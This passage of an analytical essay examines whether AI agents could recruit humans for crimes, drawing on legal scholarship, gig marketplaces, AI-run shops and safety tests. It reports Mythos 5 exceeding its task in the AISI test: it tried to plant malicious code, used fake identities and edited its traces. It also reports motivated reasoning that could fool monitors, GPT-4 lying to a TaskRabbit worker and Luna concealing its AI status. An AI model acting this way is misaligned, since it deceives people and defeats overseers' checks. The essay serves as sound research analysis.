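- Guilt would normally pass up to whoever used the innocent agent, as it did to the husband. But an AI is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent.
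- The AI's user may have asked only for something legal, and its developer may not have foreseen what it would do.

In one of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise meetings. The user is horrified, the workers thought it was a normal business, and nobody has committed a crime that a court could punish.

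Krook asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who intends the crime. This count makes the problem look worse than it is. Five of the answers concern the AI, which can never be liable under current law, and a crime can be punished even if only one person involved is guilty. Many of the other answers depend on what a person knew, and Krook accepts that deliberately not asking questions may count as knowledge.

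Workers are also guilty if the task is criminal. Three of the men in the Leyton case went to prison for arson although they did not know whom the fire was for. Krook's argument therefore applies mainly to errands that are harmless on their own. It also doesn't apply to state officers who use an AI to hire people, because they would intend the crime. These officers escape punishment by living in Russia or Iran, and changing the law on AI would not alter that.

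### Reforms and their problems

Some scholars would hold AI systems themselves legally responsible. Krook rejects this because he doesn't see how a court could punish an AI system. If it banned one copy of an agent, the user could open another account. Banning the whole model would punish copies that had done nothing wrong. He is more sympathetic to a proposal to group a user's agents into a kind of company that has an identified person behind it and that courts could fine or bankrupt.

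Krook wants to make it an offence for users to knowingly bypass an AI's safety restrictions. He concedes that this could catch researchers who test those restrictions for good reasons. He also wants users to be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. He models this on the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous responsible if it escapes. He notes that a user could still argue that their agent had never misbehaved before. Strict liability would then miss the most worrying case, in which an AI behaves well until it has a reason not to.

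In theory, requiring a person to approve an agent's decisions would cover that case. But agents may make hundreds of decisions in a row, and it is often unclear which ones matter, so a busy supervisor would likely approve a request to photograph a door.

Krook would judge developers by their company's systems and safety practices, so a prosecutor would not have to find one employee who intended harm. He would add strict liability for risks to society as a whole, as the law already does for chemical pollution. The objection is that developers have tried for years and failed to stop users from getting around their safeguards, so the law might punish companies already doing their best. I find this less persuasive for large risks, since the chemical industry could say the same about leaks.

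Krook's proposal for workers seems the weakest. He is surely right that anyone an AI asks to accept a huge transfer of money should make enquiries first. But a person paid $10 to note which car is outside a house has no practical way to investigate the customer, and a rule strict enough to catch that worker would also catch many people running honest errands.

If an AI recruits people for its own ends, it may not matter much that there is no one to convict. The threat of prison would not deter the AI, and a company can close the AI's accounts or switch off its computers without proving that anybody had criminal intent. The gap in the law matters more beforehand, because users and developers who don't expect to be held responsible have less reason to monitor their agents.

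### What the company can see

None of Krook's main reforms targets the marketplace, although it is better placed than the worker to notice a crime. All the listings pass through one company, which can refuse them, record who posted them and ban the account. Other task sites already do some of this. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* requires every new project to pass moderation before work starts. Under Terac's *Opportunity Policy*, AI checks every task against a list of banned uses that includes violence and financial fraud. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bans unlawful tasks and lets the company suspend or deactivate accounts.

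RentAHuman seems to have done little screening at first, since listings that openly asked for fraudulent accounts stayed up. It could easily have done more. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that look for signs such as requests to create accounts, contact outside the site, or many openings at low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one was harmless. That leaves 51, but only 35 listings were in the six classes, and Mehta and Deshkumar do not explain the difference. They also tested the rules on the same listings they had labelled, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

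The company can screen users when it wants to. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST article signed up from Iran and learned during registration that paid listings were not available in his country.

Screening is much harder if an agent divides its project into harmless errands. None of the seven rules is aimed at reconnaissance. In terms of the earlier estimate for Ukraine, splitting a project makes people much more likely to agree and much less likely to report the approach, because they see nothing to report. That removes one of the main obstacles state recruiters face.

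But if the company checks its listings, each errand also gives it another chance to notice something odd. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 2% chance of noticing something odd about any one listing. If an agent needs 50 errands and the checks are independent, the company has about a 64% chance of noticing at least one. It would do better if it examined each account's listings together. An agent that spread its errands over several sites would be harder to catch, because no single company would see them all.

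A crime arranged through RentAHuman would also be easier to investigate than one arranged on Telegram. According to JURIST, payments on the site run through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which leave a trail to an account holder. An AI has no bank account in its own name, so it would usually be spending its user's money, and the user might notice the charges. Unlike Earl's recruits, who had good reasons to say nothing, a worker who had been tricked would have no reason to protect the employer and could give police the whole exchange.

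Errands also have limits. More than nine in ten of the February listings could be done remotely, so there is little evidence about on-site work. Watching a building divides easily into small jobs, but in the parcel plot someone still had to activate the devices, and no wording would have made that look like an errand. Legal projects have a similar problem, because someone who signs a lease for an AI takes on months of obligations under their own name, which is a lot to ask of a stranger who applied for a $25 job. For such projects, an AI would need people who keep working for it, as the staff at Andon Market did.

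## Andon Market: an AI that hired and managed staff

Andon Market is a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells books, candles, prints and board games. An AI agent called Luna has managed it since it opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in the real world, signed a three-year lease. It then gave Luna $100,000, a company bank card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, co-founder Axel Backlund says the aim is to see how AI models behave in situations he expects to become common.

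Unlike RentAHuman, the shop provides a record of people who worked for an AI for months. Much of that record comes from Andon Labs, which has a product to promote. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses to run such businesses. The company's business also includes finding ways that agents fail, so admitting Luna's mistakes does it little harm. However, reporters have visited the shop and spoken to staff, and their accounts are no more flattering than the company's.

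### Hiring without mentioning the AI

Luna could order stock but not put it on shelves. The company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, says the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed. More than 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed about 20 of them, with its camera off, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that some applicants got an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had never worked in a shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers.

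Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job advert would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". It was much more open with customers. A sign in the shop read "First AI run store!!!", and Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned".

As far as the published accounts show, nobody told Luna to hide that it was an AI. It had an ordinary commercial aim, judged that candour would get in the way, and didn't mention it. A misaligned AI would have much stronger reasons to do the same. Luna's silence was far milder than a false flag, since Luna answered people who asked, but few applicants would think to ask whether an interviewer was human.

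There is little evidence on whether Luna was right that good applicants would be put off. The students' interest suggests that an AI employer attracts some people, although Luna did not want to hire them. Moneywise reports that one person Luna hired had been wary of a scam, a sensible reaction to a faceless employer that makes quick offers, but took the job anyway. An AI that offered legal work at a real address could probably overcome this suspicion more easily than a Telegram account could.

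### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one when the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. Six would still be twice the number needed for a warning if they fell within 30 days.

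The same employee ignored Luna's instructions. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a request to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended, and the employee ignored the message.

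The Next Web says Luna responded to the lateness with a series of warnings over several months and arranged extra training. But it had lost track of the handbook, and Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in, asking it to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended a formal warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that staff also told it about the earlier warnings, and that it agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. It had apparently lost track of those warnings too. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation to dismiss the employee and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought the news should come in a conversation, which meant a human had to deliver it.

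On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that, to its knowledge, Luna was the first AI boss to fire a human employee. This gives Luna too much credit, because it would have settled for a warning had it not been asked a leading question about whether the employee was really the right fit. When Andon Labs replayed the case with other AI models, the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated more. The replays tested only that decision, so they can't show whether those models would have noticed over several months, without being asked, that there was a decision to make.

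Luna then recommended a replacement who may have been underqualified and had missed their first interview, an odd choice after dismissing someone for lateness.

### Other problems, and what the staff thought

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also fabricated statements about tea and the lease.

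Luna was better at reacting to immediate events than to patterns that developed over time. RetailWire reports that Luna added stricter phone rules to the handbook after a single camera image showed a worker using a phone during a quiet hour. But it did not look up an existing rule after 17 late arrivals spread over weeks.

The staff's opinions of Luna vary. One told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". In an IEEE Spectrum piece quoted by Slashdot, a clerk named Felix said it was "almost like I'm running the store", but he called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on TIME, says employees found having an algorithm for a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". None of these accounts suggests that Luna got people to work especially hard.

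After about five months, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of nearly $8,000 a month. That figure may leave out rent and wages, which could easily have cost more. Lukas Petersson, the other co-founder, blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense.

### The Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under a second agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, says Mona had a budget of $21,000 and sent the baristas instructions over the workplace messaging app Slack. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. Fortune reports that it also screened CVs, interviewed people by phone and made offers, and that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

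Mona's daily management was poor. It told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned, according to InternetUA. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, says Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Andon Labs also says the baristas eventually displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

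By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, much of it on setup. Sales have not picked up since. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

The baristas could correct Mona because they knew they were working in a café and could see that it had no stove. An AI that hid the purpose of a job from its workers would lose this help. Daniilas Jencius, the courier in the parcel plot, could tell his handler that he couldn't find the right grave, but he couldn't say whether burying SIM cards there made sense.

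Mona also bothered people who had never agreed to take part. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed its own sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back. Willison thinks this is unethical and wants a person to check any action that affects outsiders. Such emails would also be a practical problem for an AI trying to avoid attention, since a supplier is likely to remember a customer who repeatedly sends them.

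### Bad memory or too much distance

Some of these failures came from the AI models of the time, and others would affect anyone managing a shop remotely. The table sorts a few more incidents.

| What happened | Agent | Would a better model prevent it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to hire a painter for the shopfront who was based in Afghanistan | Luna | Almost certainly | The Next Web |
| Ordered bread too late, so baristas took sandwiches off the menu | Mona | Probably | Landymore |
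| Kept asking a clerk to remove an electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster | Luna | Probably, but anyone in the shop would have seen what it was | Slashdot |
| Asked a clerk to check something in the back, which he sometimes ignored so as not to leave the shop floor | Luna | No, and he may have been right | Slashdot |
| Went offline and left a clerk who had no authority to take payment | Luna | No, but giving the clerk that authority would | The Next Web |

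Sources disagree about which of Anthropic's models Luna used. The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed say Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched between them during the summer. Stronger models have come out since, so the shop's first months are a poor guide to what the best models could do in December 2026.

Forgetting caused the most trouble. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Mona loses track of an order once it drops out of that window. Luna and Mona run on models from different companies but forgot things in similar ways, so the problem isn't peculiar to Claude or Gemini. It could lie partly in the software that Andon Labs built around them. A short program that counted late arrivals and showed Luna the total every Monday would probably have flagged the lateness months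 earlier. The weakness offers little lasting reassurance, because better models may not have it and a capable agent with information about it could write such a program itself.

Judgement about people may improve more slowly. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Customers talked it into giving away stock, and it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. According to The Next Web, a later version with a better model and better tools brought in more money but was still naive about contracts and impostors. A handler needs good judgement about people, because recruits like Alexander Granovsky make many excuses for work they haven't done.

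Distance explains the snack run better than forgetting does. Luna gave a clear order at the right moment, but the employee ignored it because Luna could not physically stop them. Dylan Earl's handler was also unable to stop Earl from burning the warehouse too early, but could at least refuse to pay him. Luna had no such leverage because Andon Labs guaranteed the workers' wages, so an AI that paid by the task might have more control. Luna could watch its staff through security cameras, which no handler on Telegram can do, yet it still let 11 late arrivals pass without logging them.

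Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and he is probably right. But the useful comparison is with a person who manages a shop only by phone, email and camera, and nobody has tested that.

### What Andon Labs did for Luna

Thirteen days after opening, Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name. It says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the rota, most without human input. Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure of strategy, according to the post. The post deserves some caution because Luna has made false statements elsewhere, including about its own lease. But the examples fit with Moneywise's report that Andon Labs approves large purchases. Luna ran the shop from day to day, while the company kept control of anything with serious legal or financial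 consequences.

Workers have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections. The company wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "for now". Felix and his colleagues knew that Andon Labs would pay them even if Luna lost all its money. The guarantee is a good policy for an experiment, but it means nobody has yet tested whether people would stay with an AI that had no company behind it.

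The shop and the café support part of the argument about AI. An AI can find willing workers in an ordinary job market, interview them and give them instructions for months, even when it manages them badly. It does not need to find people as desperate as Iran's recruits or as keen as Earl. Becoming an employer would be harder. According to the post under Luna's name, Luna can't create accounts on some websites, even with permission. Mona could apply for its permit because the police website did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use. A lease or an employment contract needs a person or a company to sign it.

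An AI acting alone could ask a recruit to sign the lease, or to register a company that would sign it. The AI would then depend heavily on that person, who would control the premises and the bank account and could keep the money. Luna failed for months to deal with an employee who kept arriving late, and it would have been in a weak position if that employee had also signed the lease.

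## The July 2026 test in which an AI pressed a real software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI pressured someone who had not agreed to work with it, unlike Luna's staff, who had applied for their jobs, and the workers on RentAHuman, who had signed up to run errands. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A person had to approve the code, so Mythos 5 invented other people to argue for it.

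Russian and Iranian handlers recruit strangers because it is their job, so their record cannot show whether an AI would manipulate anyone without being told to. The July test offers some evidence.

### An exercise with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AISI told AI agents to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The runs covered two versions of the challenge and seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction.

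In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's analysis of its own model, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, affected real people and organisations.

Mistakes in the set-up explain some of this. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still targeted outsiders.

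### How Mythos 5 treated the maintainer

The project was on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a project there, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) says the attempt lasted 34 hours.

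When someone challenged the proposal in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The maintainer refused to approve the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

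The fake supporters worked a little like a false flag. A caller in Ukraine claims the authority of the SSU, whereas Mythos 5 made it look as if ordinary users wanted the change. The request was also much smaller. Approving other people's code is a normal part of a maintainer's work, so a careless maintainer could say yes without being frightened or greedy. But a maintainer can also read the code and see what it does.

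Mythos 5 did not get what it wanted from the maintainer, but agents did cooperate with one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. This was the closest the incident came to recruitment, and it worked without pay or threats because the agents already had the same task. An AI that could get help from other AI systems would need fewer people, at least for computer work.

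### Telling the model that the maintainer was real

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This could excuse its behaviour, since attacking a character would be harmless, so AISI investigated whether it would have stopped if it had known the people were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats this as a question of alignment, which includes whether a model respects the limits it has been given.

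Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 proposed its malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access.

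Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts, counting those where it only made preparations. Yet after about four clarifications, it usually answered direct questions correctly, saying that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly prohibiting an attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 3% to 30%, but the drop from 25 is far too large to be chance. Mythos 5 responded much more to a prohibition than to information about harm. A prohibition helps only if someone thinks of it beforehand, and AISI had not expected to need one.

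Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated:

- In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants.
- In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one.
- In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. It was 2026.

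The second reason is the most worrying because it treats the wrongness of an act as evidence that the act isn't really happening. A model that reasons this way could respond to strong reasons not to harm someone by becoming more confident that the person isn't real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that let Mythos 5 carry on. They suspect that its training favoured reasoning that helps complete tasks, but they lacked the information to check. They also warn that such reasoning can mislead the software that monitors AI models. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An AI that recruited people might escape notice in the same way if its reasoning treated them as not real.

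### Newer models

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
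| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |

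Newer models did better only at Anthropic, while at OpenAI the rate rose with each model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities. But in 89% of runs it correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it may behave differently when it judges the people to be real.

The improvement at Anthropic could be due to better training or to greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which it is. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of later Anthropic models. AISI therefore can't tell from the later models' better behavior in tests whether they would behave as well outside them.

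GPT-5.5 made no attacks, mostly because something was in its way, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which is good, but its true rate of attempts could still be close to 1%.

Mythos 5 sometimes gave up because it could not create an account. In one run, the obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. A person could have solved it in seconds, and three years earlier another AI had got a person to solve one for it.

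### The TaskRabbit worker and Jaswant Singh Chail

In March 2023, OpenAI published an account of safety tests on its new model, GPT-4. In one test, run by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 asked a worker on the task site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had GPT-4 reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

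The testers set GPT-4's goal and suggested TaskRabbit, although people often retell the test as a story about an AI that decided to hire a human. Because this version of GPT-4 could not use a web browser, a researcher carried out its steps on the site and relayed the messages. GPT-4 came up with the lie on its own. The test is therefore fair evidence that a model would deceive a worker when the truth was inconvenient, but very weak evidence that it would think of hiring one. An agent today could do the researcher's part itself through a site like RentAHuman.

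The other case, which Krook also discusses, involved no task. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this wise. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

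Chail, who was mentally ill, had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family before he used the app. The chatbot, Sarai, had no plan and would probably have praised almost any ambition he described. So it did not recruit him, and nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

But much of what Dylan Earl got from his handler was also encouragement, and the chatbot Sarai gave Chail something similar by accident. An AI with a plan could encourage someone deliberately, though it would first have to find a person like Chail, and most people who confide in a chatbot are not planning to kill anyone.

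### Whether an AI would try to recruit people

In the July test, AISI set the goal but left the method to Mythos 5, and nobody told it to deceive anyone. The test therefore gives some support to the premise that an AI would try to use people at all, which the argument about AI needs and the state cases cannot supply. An AI could do this without wanting power or disliking humans. It might get stuck on an ordinary task and use a person to get past the obstacle.

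The evidence is much weaker for an AI with goals of its own. According to AISI, Mythos 5 did all this to complete the task it had been set, and nothing in the published findings suggests a hidden aim. Karnofsky worries about an AI that would work against its users. A model that cheats on their behalf may be dangerous, but they can still change the task or end it.

Another limitation is that the behaviour came from an artificial test with the safeguards off. AISI says that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic, however, describes a case outside testing. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. Anthropic interprets the attack as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. Somebody had set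 the agent running and may have influenced its manner, so this case does not show an AI acting entirely on its own initiative either.

Even a very low rate of such behaviour could matter if there are enough agents. If agents attempted a million long tasks a day, one in a thousand got stuck on something a person could unblock, and the agent tried to manipulate someone in 0.3% of those cases, there would be three attempts at manipulation a day. The 0.3% is Mythos 5.1's rate in a very different setting, and the other inputs are invented. Most of the attempts would presumably fail, but so do most of Russia's approaches on Telegram.

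None of these cases involved a recruit in the full sense. Mythos 5 sought one approval from the maintainer, GPT-4 sought help with one puzzle, and Sarai sought nothing. None of the three gave anyone a series of tasks, as a handler would. Luna did manage people for months, but the work was legal. No one has shown an AI combining Luna's persistence with Mythos 5's dishonesty, although no obvious technical barrier prevents it.

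A more direct test would give an agent money, an account on a hiring site and a task it could finish only by getting somebody to do something wrong. Researchers could have other AI models play the workers, but the GPT-6 Astra results show that an agent may realise the workers aren't real people. Using real workers would avoid this problem, but it would mean deliberately putting strangers under the kind of pressure that AISI put on a maintainer by mistake.

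## What a state supplies that an AI would have to find

A test that gave an AI agent money and an account on a hiring site would give it two things that Russian and Iranian handlers get from their governments. The handlers do not have to earn the fees they offer, and police investigating a fire cannot enter their offices. The table lists seven things that states provided in the cases so far, with an assessment of whether an AI pursuing its own goals could get them.

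| | What the state provided | Could an AI get it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | People who type messages, sometimes for months | Yes, it can do this itself | Fair on winning trust, poor on talking people into crimes |
| Money | Small fees and several ways to pay them | The sums, probably; secure accounts, less easily | Good on prices, poor on what an AI could keep |
| Choice of targets | Addresses, and sometimes a person's movements | Buildings, yes; people's movements, less easily | Moderate, from criminal cases |
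| Materials | Finished incendiary devices and explosives | Legal goods, yes; weapons, only through criminals | Good that the most dangerous plots needed them |
| Intermediaries | Old acquaintances, fixers and criminal networks | Partly, if a recruit brings friends | Good that most recruits worked with others |
| Refuge | A country that will not hand over the handler | Not for recruits, and perhaps only briefly for itself | Moderate, and going out of date |
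| Willingness to lose people | Replacements, and little to fear from an arrest | It may not mind losing recruits, but what they reveal could end its plans | Mostly argument |

### A week of chatting with an AI

The most relevant experiment on conversation concerns romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends a stranger over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. The researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people for a week in a study of how relationships form online, but one of the two was an AI agent. The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, by text only.

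The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o, both now old models. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The agent and the human partners all followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. On average, the volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human (p = 0.007; chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

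The trust result is firmer than the result for the apps. By an exact test for paired answers, the gap between ten and four installs is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may just have preferred the tool. The staff also chatted as part of their normal jobs, while many real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better than their staff.

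Once the volunteers learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which makes small oddities look like obvious signs. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had noticed no difference would have guessed right only about half the time. The AI seems to have left clues that people ignored until they had a reason to consider them. A public warning that recruiters may be AI systems might therefore have helped in 2025, although newer models probably leave fewer clues.

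Installing an app is also much less serious than burning a car. The experiment shows that an AI could win trust that a recruiter might use, but it cannot show how many people would commit a crime for a partner they trusted. Recruiters may not lack trust anyway, since Privet Bot's operator was often brusque and still got a warehouse burned.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia. In one group of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that ran a whole scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and that senior staff always took over to get the victim's money.

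Scam bosses will presumably automate whatever is profitable to automate. If they kept experienced people for the decisive request, they probably did not trust an AI with it. But those interviews ended in 2025, and the price and quality of AI have changed a lot since then.

Automatic filters would not have stopped the friendly part of such a conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting chats, and none correctly identified any of them. The simulation left out the request for money, so the chats contained only kindness. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which are full of threats and demands. A filter would probably miss a recruiter's chat until the first illegal task, when the chat would become fairly easy to flag.

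### Who the recruits are, and whom they meet

Most known recruits worked with other people, whereas the argument about AI tends to assume a recruit who deals only with an account on a phone. In data on 172 perpetrators that ICCT compiled with GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, about 90% acted with at least one other person. Friends did much of the recruiting among the young, and old acquaintances did much of it among Ukrainian refugees.

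The 90% figure is a share of perpetrators, so it overstates the share of operations that involved a group. If groups averaged three members, 90% of perpetrators would have acted with others even if lone perpetrators had carried out a quarter of all operations. Lone recruits may also be harder to catch, since they have no accomplice to betray them. Working with others is common, but the data do not show that an operation requires it.

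Whether recruitment needs a state also depends on who brings in the other recruits. Dylan Earl found his own accomplices, as he might have done for an AI, but only a state could use someone working for the GRU in occupied Donbas to recruit an old neighbour. ICCT does not count how many recruits came by each route, so we can't tell how much of the 90% depended on the state.

ICCT sorts the 172 into five types, which overlap.

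| Type | Number | What the state added |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 25 aged 21 or under, including 11 under 18 | Little beyond an offer of quick money, often with the client's identity hidden |
| Settled diaspora from former Soviet states | The largest group | Old acquaintances who now work for Russian intelligence |
| Criminals, hooligans and extremists | 44 with a criminal record, 12 hooligans, 10 with far-right links | Contacts in prisons, and apparently a way off Russian wanted lists |
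| Believers | 26 with a clear pro-Kremlin stance | The cause |
| Travellers | About half of all perpetrators | Usually a few hundred euros, and sometimes training |

Most people in the diaspora group were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs. The travellers came mostly from countries such as Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria. The 11 Serbians arrested over provocations in France and Germany had reportedly been trained in Serbia by a twelfth man, who is still at large. An AI could explain a task by text or video, but it would have to hire an instructor for anything that needed practice in person.

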